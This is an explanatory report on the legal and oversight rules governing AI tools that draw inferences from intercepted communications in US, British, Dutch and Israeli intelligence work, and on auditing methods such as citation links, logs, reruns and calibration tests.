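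The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. An analyst's confidence in the basis for her judgment is separate from that probability. She might think it likely that a shipment has left port but have low confidence in that estimate because it depends on a single informant.

Each of these standards is hard to meet in the freight agent's case. The analyst can list the forty calls, but she cannot assess the quality of the associations that the model learned in training. If she turns a score of 0.87 into "very likely", she gives readers a probability that nobody has established. The tool's summary may also present a judgment, such as "he is a knowing member of the network", in the same tone as information, such as "he called the buyer on Tuesday". She has to notice the difference before she can tell her readers about it.

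The analyst could still comply with Directive 203 by writing that a language model had linked the man to the network on the basis of forty calls, that none of the calls mentioned missiles, that she could not establish why the model made the link, and that she had low confidence in it. The directive allows untraceable inferences as long as she describes them honestly, and a general who read that description would have little reason to act on this one.

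That safeguard depends on people inside the agencies. Each agency reviews samples of its own analysis against the standards, and analysts can take complaints to an ombudsman in the Director's office. No court or outside board enforces the standards. The CIA's planned AI coworkers are supposed to compare drafts with the agency's standards, but a program can confirm that a draft uses the word "likely" in the right place without checking whether the judgment is correct.

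Information can also be lost between agencies. Because NSA reports omit sources and methods, a CIA analyst who reads that two callers are the same man may not learn that software made the match. She would then correctly describe the match to her own readers as signals intelligence, but without telling them that it came from software, which is what they most need to know.

### The 2024 framework and the 2026 memorandum

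In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25. The detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It prohibited some uses of AI and set conditions for others that it called "high-impact".

Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. FedScoop also mentions restrictions on using it to estimate casualties or detect a person's emotional state. The rule most relevant to intelligence analysis barred agencies from circulating reports based solely on AI output unless a warning made this clear to readers. The CIA had produced its first AI-generated intelligence report by April 2026, while this rule was still formally in force, but whether that report carried a warning is not public.

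High-impact uses included classifying someone as a terrorist or other national security threat when this could affect the person's liberty, job or right to enter the country. The tool that put the freight agent in the network would probably have qualified. Before a high-impact use, an agency had to assess the risks and test the system in realistic conditions. It also had to train the system's users, partly to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Each agency also needed a governance board and a chief AI officer. The officer could waive the conditions on high-impact uses if they would seriously obstruct the agency's work, so even this framework left enforcement to the agencies.

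President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum does not name the framework, but the phrase almost certainly covers it, since the White House had issued the framework and NSM-25 together. The new memorandum has no comparable list of prohibited uses and no high-impact category, and it does not require a warning on reports written by AI.

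The memorandum keeps some general principles. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which were already forbidden. Commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for respecting privacy law. Systems must undergo testing and be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor how a system operates and what results it produces, and to correct it. None of the four terms requires anyone to be able to explain a particular output, so a classifier could satisfy them all without giving the analyst a reason for its score.

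The memorandum also orders a government committee on national security systems and the president's budget office to replace the old rules with a new policy on AI in those systems. They had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue it. The policy must match the guidance for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". That guidance has its own high-impact category, with testing, monitoring and human oversight, so something like the old conditions could return. But the memorandum does not require anyone to publish the policy, and a second set of rules will go into a classified annex. The committee usually deals with cybersecurity, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out the NSA director's central role in securing the systems the committee deals with. The NSA is therefore well placed to shape a policy that will govern it.

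The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) said the new memorandum pays lip service to constitutional rights. Judging by the public text, EPIC is right that specific protections have gone, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether the new policy or the annex has restored any of them. The memorandum does not affect the duty to evaluate AI that Congress imposed in December 2025, because a president cannot rescind a statute.

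### Britain and the Netherlands

Britain gives judges a larger role in individual decisions. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an interception warrant signed by a minister usually needs approval from a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, before it takes effect. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads these judges and a team of inspectors. Agencies must give them the documents, information and system access they ask for, so an inspector could look up what an AI tool had inferred about the freight agent. The Commissioner reports every year to the prime minister, who publishes the report with secret passages removed. The Commissioner can refuse to approve a warrant but has no general power to withdraw a faulty conclusion from circulation.

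A Technology Advisory Panel helps the Commissioner and ministers understand new techniques and ways to make them less intrusive. In 2025 it published an aid for assessing whether a use of AI is proportionate, meaning that it intrudes on people's privacy no more than its purpose justifies. Assessing proportionality addresses the problem more directly than counting permitted searches, because an untested classifier that sweeps in thousands of freight agents to find one smuggler is harder to justify than an accurate one. A commissioner therefore has reason to ask about a classifier's error rate. But the panel only advises, and neither it nor the Commissioner approves AI tools themselves.

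Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal for free. The tribunal can see secret evidence, cancel warrants, order an agency to destroy records and award compensation. In January 2023 it found that MI5, the domestic security service, had held people's data unlawfully for years, but it declined to cancel the warrants involved. The freight agent would have trouble using the tribunal because he does not know that a tool has placed him in a network. If he complained on a hunch and lost, the tribunal would not tell him whether he had been under surveillance.

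Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 comes close to giving people a right to an explanation. It entitles them to know "the reasoning underlying the processing" when an intelligence service applies the results to them. The service can refuse where national security requires it, and a minister can sign a certificate confirming that it does. Privacy International cites exemptions of this kind when it concludes that British agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences". That conclusion seems too sweeping, since judges approve warrants and inspectors can enter the agencies' premises, but it is a fairer description of the rules written specifically for AI.

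The Netherlands assigns approval and later review to separate bodies. When a minister authorises one of the more intrusive powers, such as hacking or bulk interception, a committee called the TIB checks whether the authorisation is lawful. If the TIB finds that it is not, the operation cannot start. Another body, the CTIVD, has direct access to the services' systems, examines what they do afterwards and publishes its reports. Because the two bodies are separate, the CTIVD does not review operations that it approved itself. But the TIB must decide before anyone knows what the data will show, and it cannot foresee every inference that a program will draw.

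A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved some of these checks from before an operation to during it. For certain operations against countries with offensive cyber programmes, the CTIVD supervises while the operation is running and can order the services to stop. The services can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Such supervision suits AI better than a single decision at the start, because a tool's conclusions change as data arrives.

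In 2022 the CTIVD had already reported on commercial tools that search huge collections of online and leaked data about people, and found that the law did not provide an adequate basis for their use. Dutch law also forbids the services to take measures against a person solely on the basis of automated data analysis. A Dutch analyst would therefore need something besides the tool's conclusion before her service acted against the freight agent, although the law does not specify how much.

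### Israel

Israeli military intelligence, whose signals intelligence arm is Unit 8200, has no specialist overseer comparable to the British Commissioner or the Dutch CTIVD. A 2002 statute governs the Shin Bet, the civilian security service, and makes it answerable to the government and a parliamentary committee. No similar public statute covers the military intelligence directorate as a whole. Israel's wiretapping law lets a minister authorise interception on national security grounds when the head of military intelligence asks. The Attorney General receives reports, but a judge does not have to approve the interception beforehand.

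The bodies that provide outside review have much wider responsibilities. A subcommittee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, oversees the intelligence services in closed sessions. It can question officials but does not approve individual operations. The State Comptroller can audit the army, demand its records and recommend changes, but parliament can keep parts of his reports secret. The Supreme Court hears petitions against the military, including from Palestinians in the occupied territories, and can issue binding orders. It also accepts secret evidence that petitioners may not see. But people can challenge only decisions they know about, and someone whom a program has linked to an armed group will rarely know. The questions these bodies have asked about AI-generated inferences are largely secret. The army's lawyers also review its methods, but they are part of the military.

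### The exemptions in Europe's AI rules

The two main European agreements on AI do little to fill these gaps. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on providers and users of high-risk systems, including documentation, logging and human oversight, but Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, which is why the exclusion exists and why it is hard to narrow.

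The EU AI Act's national security exemption covers only systems used exclusively for that purpose, so the Act applies if a police force adopts an intelligence service's network-mapping tool for ordinary criminal cases. A company that sells a general-purpose LLM in Europe has duties under the Act even if an intelligence service is among its customers. But if the service uses the model only to analyse intercepts, the Act does not require it to log or explain its conclusions.

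The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The UK, the US, Israel and the EU signed on the first day. Under Article 3(2), a country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. The human rights clause adds little for European countries, because the European Convention on Human Rights already binds them. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that the European Convention requires safeguards at each stage of bulk interception, from independent approval at the start to review afterwards.

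### What European courts have required of algorithms

Court rulings on borders and policing have come closer to the problem of analysts who cannot audit what a system infers. An EU directive requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to police units, which compare it with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive but restricted how the units could use it. The criteria had to be "pre-determined", which the court held ruled out self-learning systems that could change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human review.

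The court reasoned that if nobody can discover why a program flagged a passenger, the officer who reviews the match has no basis for checking it, and the passenger cannot properly challenge it in court. The judges also had figures from 2018 and 2019, when human checks showed that at least five out of every six people identified by the automated comparison had been wrongly flagged. The ruling does not ban machine learning altogether. A unit could presumably use it to suggest criteria, as long as a person approved them before they took effect. A frozen model whose weights nobody can interpret is a harder case, because it does not change its own criteria but its matches are just as hard to explain.

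The judgment concerns police units under an EU directive and does not bind an intelligence service that analyses its own intercepts. EU law can still apply to national security work when a government makes private companies do part of it. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the same court considered a French scheme that required telecom companies to run automated analysis on their customers' records. It allowed this only during a serious threat to national security and under review by a court or independent body. It also required a person to re-examine each match before the authorities acted on it.

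In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a Hamburg law that let police combine and search their databases automatically. It also struck down most of the effect of a similar law in Hesse, which was using software from the American company Palantir. The court held that automated analysis needs its own justification, even when police already hold the data lawfully, because it can produce new knowledge about a person and so intrudes on privacy in its own right. The more data the police combine and the more open-ended the method, the stronger the justification has to be. For the most intrusive kinds of analysis, police need specific signs of a danger to something as important as life or liberty.

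On this reasoning, an agency would need a legal basis for drawing a conclusion about the freight agent, separate from the one for recording his calls. American rules mostly cover collecting and searching communications, and they have no equivalent requirement for inferences. The German judges also warned that self-learning systems can become detached from the people who programmed them and hard for the state to supervise. They added that software from private or foreign suppliers could be manipulated without anyone noticing.

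The decision left room for new laws. Hesse rewrote its provision in 2023 and kept its software. Bavaria passed a law for its own Palantir system. In July 2025 the Society for Civil Rights, a German campaign group, challenged that law before the same court, arguing that the law let police search the data of people who weren't suspected of anything.

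## The view that existing rules suffice because a human analyst decides

American officials and most defenders of Section 702 think the law should apply to what people do, whereas the German judges treated automated analysis as an intrusion in itself. The Americans see software that sorts and scores calls as a tool, like an index, and hold a person responsible for what happens next. If the freight agent is American, a particular analyst has to decide to search for his calls, record why, judge what she finds and put her name to the report. Kosiba's promise that a person will always check a model's output and Ellis's assurance that AI coworkers will not do analysts' thinking both depend on this idea.

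### What the analyst contributes

Under existing law, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, an analyst who wants to query Section 702 data must have a foreign intelligence purpose, choose terms that are not overly broad and record facts that justify the search. At the NSA, the agency's lawyers must also approve any search term that identifies an American before the analyst uses it. Congress added further rules for the FBI in 2024, which Klein (2026) listed for the Senate Judiciary Committee in *Review and Reform*. They include a written justification in advance, a Justice Department audit of every search for an American within 180 days, and a ban on involvement by political appointees.

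Adam Klein, who runs a security law centre at the University of Texas and used to chair the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, told senators that nobody had documented an intentional abuse of Section 702 in nearly two decades. He also said the FBI's searches for Americans had fallen from almost 4 million in 2021 to 5,518 in 2024. Critics describe a long history of abuse, and Homeland Security News Wire argues that the official count leaves out searches officials ran through filter tools.

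Klein worries more about the searches that nobody runs. Before Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, the government already held emails he had sent to the terrorist cleric Anwar al-Awlaki. In one, Hasan wrote that he assumed a suicide bombing aimed at enemy soldiers was acceptable even if it also killed innocent people. A commission later found that investigators should have searched their own database for a reply from Awlaki. Klein also cites a more recent case in which an FBI search revealed a link between someone in the US and a foreign terrorist group, and agents stopped an attack within weeks. He was defending searches by people, but his reasoning also supports using software to connect messages that nobody has thought to compare.

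Defenders add that machines can protect privacy by reducing how many private communications people read or hear. An analyst looking for the buyer's suppliers might otherwise have to play 2,000 calls, many of them about private matters such as a divorce or a health problem. If software picks out 40, no one at the agency listens to the other 1,960. This benefits the people on those calls, but it doesn't help someone whose call the software picked out by mistake.

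Another argument for keeping the existing rules is competition. Klein notes that Russia's SORM system gives the security services direct access to phone and internet traffic and keeps it in a searchable database, without the court review that Section 702 requires. American agency leaders make a similar point about AI, citing advances by China and Iran. On this view, if the NSA had to wait until it could explain every inference, rivals who felt no such obligation would get ahead. That is a good reason to adopt useful tools quickly, but a weak reason to skip testing them, because an agency gains nothing from wrongly placing a freight agent in a missile network, however quickly it does so.

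Defenders also argue that human judgment is opaque too. A language analyst who has listened to the buyer for three years may be sure he is lying about the late delivery, but able to say only that he sounds wrong. Agencies have always relied on such hunches. People can also be mistaken about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position when asked why, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. If an agency may act on an experienced analyst's hunch, defenders can reasonably ask why a model's inferences should have to be explainable. Even Directive 203 requires an analyst to describe only her sources, her assumptions and how uncertain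 she is, not how her mind works.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants every system's inner workings explained before an agency may use it, but human and machine opacity differ. A colleague can ask the analyst what struck her about the buyer's voice, play her another recording, or remind her that she was wrong about him last year. Engineers can test a model on far more calls than any analyst could hear, but this helps only if they know the right answers, and agencies seldom do. A model's mistakes also spread further, because every analyst who uses it gets the same ones.

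The comparison fails completely when the analyst suspects the freight agent only because the tool flagged him. The report then rests entirely on the tool's inference.

### Processing and querying

The legal version of this view depends on distinguishing between processing data and querying it. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, does not protect foreigners abroad, so the NSA can collect the buyer's calls without a warrant. All four appellate courts that have considered whether the NSA may also keep what an American says on such calls found this reasonable.

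The calls then sit in a database. Section 702 defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve the contents of communications or information about them, but does not mention what software may do to the calls before anyone retrieves them. In 2023 the NSA filled this gap by rewriting its procedures. "Processing" now covers any step needed to make the data intelligible and any step a machine initiates to "identify, curate, label, or organize" it, and the procedures exclude processing from the definition of a query. *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives labelling and indexing as examples and points out that analysts often cannot run a query until software has done this work.

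Under the definition, a step is not processing if it shows information to a person, or if a machine, with nobody looking, produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it for an investigation, for intelligence analysis or to prevent something.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the new wording in April 2023. It reasoned that retrieval is the essential part of a query, and that everything from the typed term to the displayed result is a single action. Congress had regulated queries to protect Americans' privacy, and the court held that privacy is at stake when someone inspects or uses information. Turning a recording into searchable text does neither, because nobody inspects or uses the text until someone retrieves it.

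The court thought the processing might even improve privacy. It also examined a classified NSA system that automatically creates smaller datasets from a larger pool of intercepts, and found that the smaller datasets were less likely to contain information about Americans. Analysts still had to submit an ordinary query to see what was in them.

But the judges accepted that automated analysis could "significantly disadvantage U.S. persons" without anyone reading a message, and gave the example of an algorithm that adds an American to the no-fly list. Under the limit on affirmative use, a program that automatically put the freight agent on the list because of his calls would not count as processing and would have to follow the rules for queries.

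An automated program would struggle to meet the existing rules, because they require a justification based on facts before the search. An analyst can point to a customs record or a tip from a foreign partner, but when a program searches the database for suspicious patterns, its justification comes from the same messages it needs a justification to search. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* concludes that the court has in effect required a human to start every query, although the court did not expressly rule this.

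The note allows an exception for a system that could give its reasons without first opening the database. A current LLM that had read the customs record could write a specific and fluent justification for searching the agent's number, though this may have seemed remote in 2023. The court has not publicly decided whether it would accept a justification that no person wrote.

In 2024 the court considered a CIA tool that mines Section 702 data as soon as it arrives. An analyst must opt in to the tool when submitting a query, and it returns only information related to the query terms. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications* reports that Judge Anthony Trenga described it as a "new capability" for reviewing large volumes of information efficiently, and that the government redacted the details. ODNI (2024) describes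 the tool as a more efficient way to process information that "does not involve a query". The CIA's procedures do not define processing, so the court extended its reasoning about the NSA's procedures. It held that the tool complied with Section 702 because the tool retrieves information only after an analyst has submitted a proper query.

An analyst who uses such a tool therefore decides when to ask a question but may have little influence over the answer, because the tool could have linked the freight agent to the missile network weeks before she asked.

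### The freight agent's call under these rules

No published ruling covers a case quite like the freight agent's, but the NSA's definition resolves most of it. Suppose he is American and his call with the buyer has just arrived. Software transcribes and translates it, matches his voice to an older recording and attaches the label "probable network member, 0.87", which nobody has seen yet. All of this counts as identifying, labelling or organising data, so it is processing, and nobody has to give a reason for it.

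The software then ranks the call. If it only stores a priority score, that is still processing. If an analyst searches for the buyer's number and the score puts the agent's call third in her results, the ranking is part of her query. She has to justify the search for the buyer, but the query rules do not require anyone to justify the order of the results. She also does not need the lawyers' approval required for searches using an American's details, because she used the buyer's. She may still learn more about the agent than about the buyer. If she reports what she finds, minimisation rules may require her to mask the agent's name, but they do not require anyone to check whether the label is correct.

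A queue of recommended calls waiting for an analyst each morning, like the one the NSA hoped for in a leaked memo, goes beyond processing because it shows her calls without her having searched for anything.

The software might alert an analyst that an American may be helping the missile programme. If a colleague had set it to watch for the agent's phone number, the number would be a search term, and the colleague should have recorded a justification beforehand. An alert is harder to classify if the program noticed the agent because of the pattern of his calls. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* treats any automated action that presents data for human inspection as a query. That fits the purpose of the rules, but the statute refers to "terms", and it is not obvious that anyone used one in the second case. An agency lawyer could argue that the alert is neither processing nor a query.

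The court may resist such arguments. In an unreleased March 2026 opinion, the court treated filtering results down to one American's messages as a search for that person, according to IBTimes UK.

### Whether a machine can intrude on privacy

The surveillance court found automated processing less intrusive than human review but gave little explanation. Orin Kerr, a law professor who studies digital searches, makes a fuller argument, which *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* summarises. Kerr reads the Supreme Court's decisions as tying intrusions on privacy to human observation. On that reading, a computer that scans a million messages and reports nothing has revealed nothing to anyone. He therefore thinks courts should consider the whole process, from the query through the scan to the output, and ask what private information it exposes to a person. If the computer shows an analyst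 one message out of the million, the legal question is mainly about that message.

Most legal scholars who have written on the subject agree that a computer cannot intrude on privacy by itself. The judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 that only other people can. But Kerr leaves AI-based queries out of his analysis because they are black boxes. For example, an analyst whose keyword search returns the freight agent's call learns that someone on it said "centrifuge". If a classifier returns it instead, she learns that the call scored 0.87, and it is hard to say what fact about him that score reveals.

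The Texas note argues that Kerr's approach can still cover AI. Courts would examine what goes into the system and what comes out, without needing to understand what happens inside. The note defines "observable" broadly, as anything people can perceive or interact with. Even if nobody has read the American's messages, his name on the no-fly list is an observable result of analysing them. A label that stays inside the database is not observable, so on this theory it does him no harm until it produces an observable result.

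This test is practical because a judge can find out who saw what without knowing why a model produced a score, and agencies already keep records of their queries. However, the test covers only whether someone saw the information, so it gives a court no reason to treat a false label differently from a true one.

A more basic objection is that inference and ranking affect people before anyone observes the result, and sometimes because nobody does. If the freight agent asks in one call what the parts are for, and the software puts that call near the bottom of the queue, the analyst never sees it. She sees only the calls that make him look guilty, and her report is worse for him than it would have been with no ranking. The observation test applies only to the calls she saw, so it does not cover the one she missed.

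Defenders can correctly reply that analysts have always left most calls unheard, and that nobody has ever had a legal right to have the helpful ones played. A tired analyst with too much to review might well have missed the same call. But her mistakes would vary from day to day and differ from her colleagues', whereas a model that has learned to treat questions about the cargo as unimportant will rank such calls lower for everyone who uses it.

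*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* supports the court's approach but gives little reason to rely on the analyst's judgment. It considers three things a human could ideally do: give reasons for the machine's decision, take responsibility for it, and protect the dignity of the person under surveillance. It finds that the unpredictability of current AI undermines all three, and that the court did not seriously discuss any of them. The law involves a person because the query rules require a reason before each search, but those rules do not address whether the analyst then examines the answer or accepts it out of automation bias.

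### The Hasbajrami case

One federal appeals court took a stricter view of queries in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident who had been communicating with a foreigner whom the government was lawfully targeting under Section 702. The FBI searched the stored data using Hasbajrami's identifiers, found some of his messages and used them to obtain FISA orders to tap his communications and search his property. Agents arrested him as he tried to travel to Pakistan to join a terrorist group.

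In 2019 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the collection was reasonable, but that searching the collected messages for an American was a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and had to be reasonable in itself. It drew on cases about phones and computers, including the rule that police who lawfully seize a suspect's phone during an arrest generally still need a warrant to search it. The judges were also concerned about scale. By 2011 the government was acquiring about 250 million emails a year from American internet companies under Section 702, too many for officials to review as they came in. If domestic police could search such a store on request, the court wrote, the programme "begins to look more like a dragnet". The court left open whether the FBI had needed a warrant and sent the case back to the trial court.

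Judge LeShann DeArcy Hall answered that question in a heavily redacted opinion made public in January 2025. She held that the searches violated the Fourth Amendment because the FBI had no warrant. She accepted that the foreign intelligence exception to the warrant requirement covered the collection of Hasbajrami's messages. But she found that it did not cover the searches, because the government had not shown that they were urgent and the agents had had time to go to a judge. She still refused to suppress the evidence because she found that the agents had acted in good faith.

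In *EDNY Opinion in Hasbajrami Undermines FISA 702* (2025), George Croner, a former NSA litigation counsel, called the decision badly mistaken. He argued that the judge treated an intelligence investigation as ordinary police work and overlooked the rule that each search must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. In his view, that rule already prevents officials from rummaging through the database. He considers collection and querying parts of one process, because an agency learns nothing from messages it cannot look up.

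Croner also doubts that the courts could handle a warrant requirement. In 2023, the four agencies with access to Section 702 data ran 69,207 searches using Americans' identifiers. That year the surveillance court's 11 part-time judges issued 352 orders of the kind that require evidence about an individual, or about one for every 197 searches. The gap has probably narrowed a good deal since then, because the FBI ran most of the 2023 searches but only 5,518 in 2024, by Klein's count. Those 5,518 searches are still more than 15 times the number of orders the court issued in 2023.

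The surveillance court has repeatedly declined to follow the Second Circuit. In its 2024 opinion, it again assessed the programme as a whole and held that the programme's rules together make a search for an American reasonable without a separate constitutional test. Targeting rules confine collection to foreigners abroad, minimisation rules remove or hide irrelevant information about Americans, and query rules require a foreign intelligence purpose. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* sides with the surveillance court, arguing that a phone can contain a person's whole life, while Section 702 captures Americans' messages only when they communicate with foreign targets.

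That distinction was stronger when a search returned only messages for a person to read. Experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Lermen and colleagues showed that LLMs can infer people's politics and identities from remarks about other things. A few dozen calls about freight also cover only a small part of the agent's life, but a model may infer his religion, his sympathies and who his friends are from them. The Second Circuit's comparison with a phone seems more convincing in light of those results, although its judges were not considering AI.

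The disagreement could matter more as agencies adopt AI agents, which may break one question from an analyst into fifty searches. If the whole process from question to answer counts as a single action, as the surveillance court's reasoning suggests, one justification might cover all fifty. Under the Second Circuit's approach, each search for an American would have to be reasonable on its own. But even a warrant would do little about a faulty inference, because a judge who allowed a search for the freight agent's calls would be ruling on the facts the analyst had before the tool gave its answer.

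## The view that AI analysis can be made auditable

Some researchers, overseers and officials think agencies can make an AI system's answers checkable if they design the system for it. In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026), New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security found that the country's two intelligence agencies had adopted AI cautiously, for example to sort large amounts of data for people to analyse, and that neither relied on AI outputs to make decisions. But guidance on the tools was spread across the agencies' document systems, so he asked for one easy-to-find, up-to-date source of information on each tool. He also wants the agencies to build in procedures for outside oversight while adoption is at an early stage.

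The proposed remedies range from footnotes to cryptography. Most would provide useful information about the freight agent's case, but none would establish what he knew about the missiles.

### A source for every claim

The simplest remedy is to have the tool cite a source for each sentence it writes. If it writes that an agent called a buyer on Tuesday, the analyst can play the recording from the relevant second. The links have to lead back through every stage, for example from an English summary to the Russian transcript to the recording. Otherwise she cannot tell whether a mistake came from the summary or the translation. If the tool matched two voices, she also needs the other recording and the match score. An overseer with the same links could check the sentence without relying on the analyst's account.

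Citations can be wrong too. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Citations fully supported only about half of the engines' sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support their sentence. Today's models are much stronger, and a wrong citation is at least easy to catch.

Omissions need a different fix. Ordinary software, rather than the LLM, can count how many recordings the tool tried to open and how many it opened, and print "37 of 40" at the top of the summary. The tool can also mark which statements appear in a source and which the system inferred. Readers would then know that "he is a knowing member of the network" is an inference, but they still could not tell from the forty links underneath how the model arrived at it.

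Building such links across a whole agency is a large job. In June 2026 the CTIVD, the Dutch review committee, recommended that the country's civilian and military services, the AIVD and MIVD, look into automated data lineage, which tracks each piece of data from its origin through processing to its final use. The responsible ministers accepted the recommendation with reservations in a letter to parliament, AIVD and MIVD's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*. They wrote that the state of the services' systems made even the research complex, and that they would have to weigh the value of knowing how particular data had been used against the storage required.

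### Recording a case and running it again

Citations cover only the evidence that appears in the answer. An overseer needs a log to find out what the answer left out. For an LLM tool, a useful log would contain the analyst's question, any standing instructions the agency adds to it, the passages the search returned and their order, the version and settings of every model, any failed steps, the answer, and the analyst's later edits.

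Such a log could show whether the LLM received the call in which the freight agent asks what the parts are for. If the search ranked that call 203rd and passed only the top 200 to the LLM, a longer shortlist might have prevented the omission. If the call ranked 12th, the LLM received it but left it out, and a longer shortlist would not help. But an overseer can tell these cases apart only if the log also covers results just below the cut-off, or if the agency can repeat the search on the collection as it was at the time.

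An agency that has kept frozen copies of the models and messages can run the case again. If the randomness is fixed, the answer should be the same or nearly the same, although small rounding differences between computers can still change some words. An overseer learns more by changing something before the rerun. If she removes the call in which the agent mentions a religious holiday, and the tool no longer concludes that he sympathises with the foreign government, the call evidently affected the conclusion, and she can judge whether it should have. This test is better evidence of what influenced the model than the model's own explanation, which in some experiments made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

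Removing the forty calls one at a time takes 40 reruns. But if two calls would each support the conclusion alone, removing either one changes nothing, so she would also have to try all 780 pairs. The forty calls have more than a trillion possible combinations. This way she can find some of the calls that influenced the conclusion, but she cannot be sure of finding them all. A successful rerun also does not show that the conclusion is true.

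### Testing on cases with known answers

To measure how often a tool is right, an agency needs cases in which it later learned the truth, such as a smuggling network whose members confessed or suspects whom investigators cleared. It can restore the files to what they contained before anyone knew the outcome, run the tool, and count the people the tool wrongly flagged and the network members it missed.

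Such tests can also show how often conclusions with a given score are right. If 87 of 100 test cases that scored about 0.87 turn out to be right, the true rate for similar cases is probably between 79% and 92%, which is close to Directive 203's range for "very likely". The analyst could then write, in terms a general can use, that "in tests on closed cases, conclusions with this score were right about 87 times in 100", and an overseer could ask to see the test.

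However, the test cases have to resemble the cases the system will face in use. Smugglers who got caught may have been more careless on the phone than those who didn't. An LLM may have been trained on news reports of their trials and have memorized the verdicts. A test set usually contains a much higher share of network members than ordinary traffic does, so a score that is right 87% of the time in testing could be wrong most of the time in use. Finally, some conclusions, such as what the freight agent knew, can be tested against only a few known cases.

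### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should build models they can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, used in American criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately. Rudin therefore doubts that accuracy and readability generally conflict, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table.

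A readable version of the classifier that scored the freight agent might add points for weekly calls to the buyer, contacts already in the network and frequent changes of phone. An overseer who saw the list could object that the first two describe any freight agent who served that buyer. She could not raise that objection if she saw only the score of 0.87. Readable criteria would also meet much of what the EU's Court of Justice required of passenger screening.

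This remedy does not work for speech and ordinary text, where the strongest systems are all large neural networks. Even the short list of points depends on software that transcribed the calls and matched the voices. A sensible compromise is to let an LLM find the calls and have a readable model or a person draw the conclusion. Agencies would also have to keep the list secret, since a smuggler who learned three rules could easily evade them.

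### What a clean sample proves

Inspectors cannot check everything, so they take samples. If a share p of a tool's outputs is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. An inspector who finds no errors in 300 can work out how high p could be before a clean sample would have less than a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

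The true error rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the tool produces a million outputs, up to about 10,000 could be wrong even though the inspector found no errors.

Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a good approximation of the ceiling. Inspectors would have to check about 30,000 outputs without finding an error to lower it to 100 errors in a million. At half an hour per output, that is 15,000 hours, or nearly nine years of work for one person. The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, finding no errors in 300 outputs is compatible with an error rate of about 2%, or 20,000 in a million.

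She can do much better by choosing what to sample. Most of the million outputs will be translations and routine summaries. Perhaps 2,000 name someone as a member of a network, and a random sample of 300 from the whole million would more likely than not include none of them. If she draws all 300 from the 2,000 instead and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that no more than 18 of the 2,000 are wrong. That takes the same work and covers the outputs that could do people the most harm. But she has to choose the sample herself, and the agency has to be able to give her a complete list of the 2,000.

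### Is the tool worth the intrusion?

An accurate tool may still intrude on too many people. Computer Weekly reported that Sir Brian Leveson, Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, has warned that AI could let investigations cover far more people than was possible before. British law requires surveillance to be proportionate. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023), from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, sets out what that might mean for automated analysis. It draws on interviews with 14 people, mostly government and police lawyers and practitioners, and lists questions under six headings: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources.

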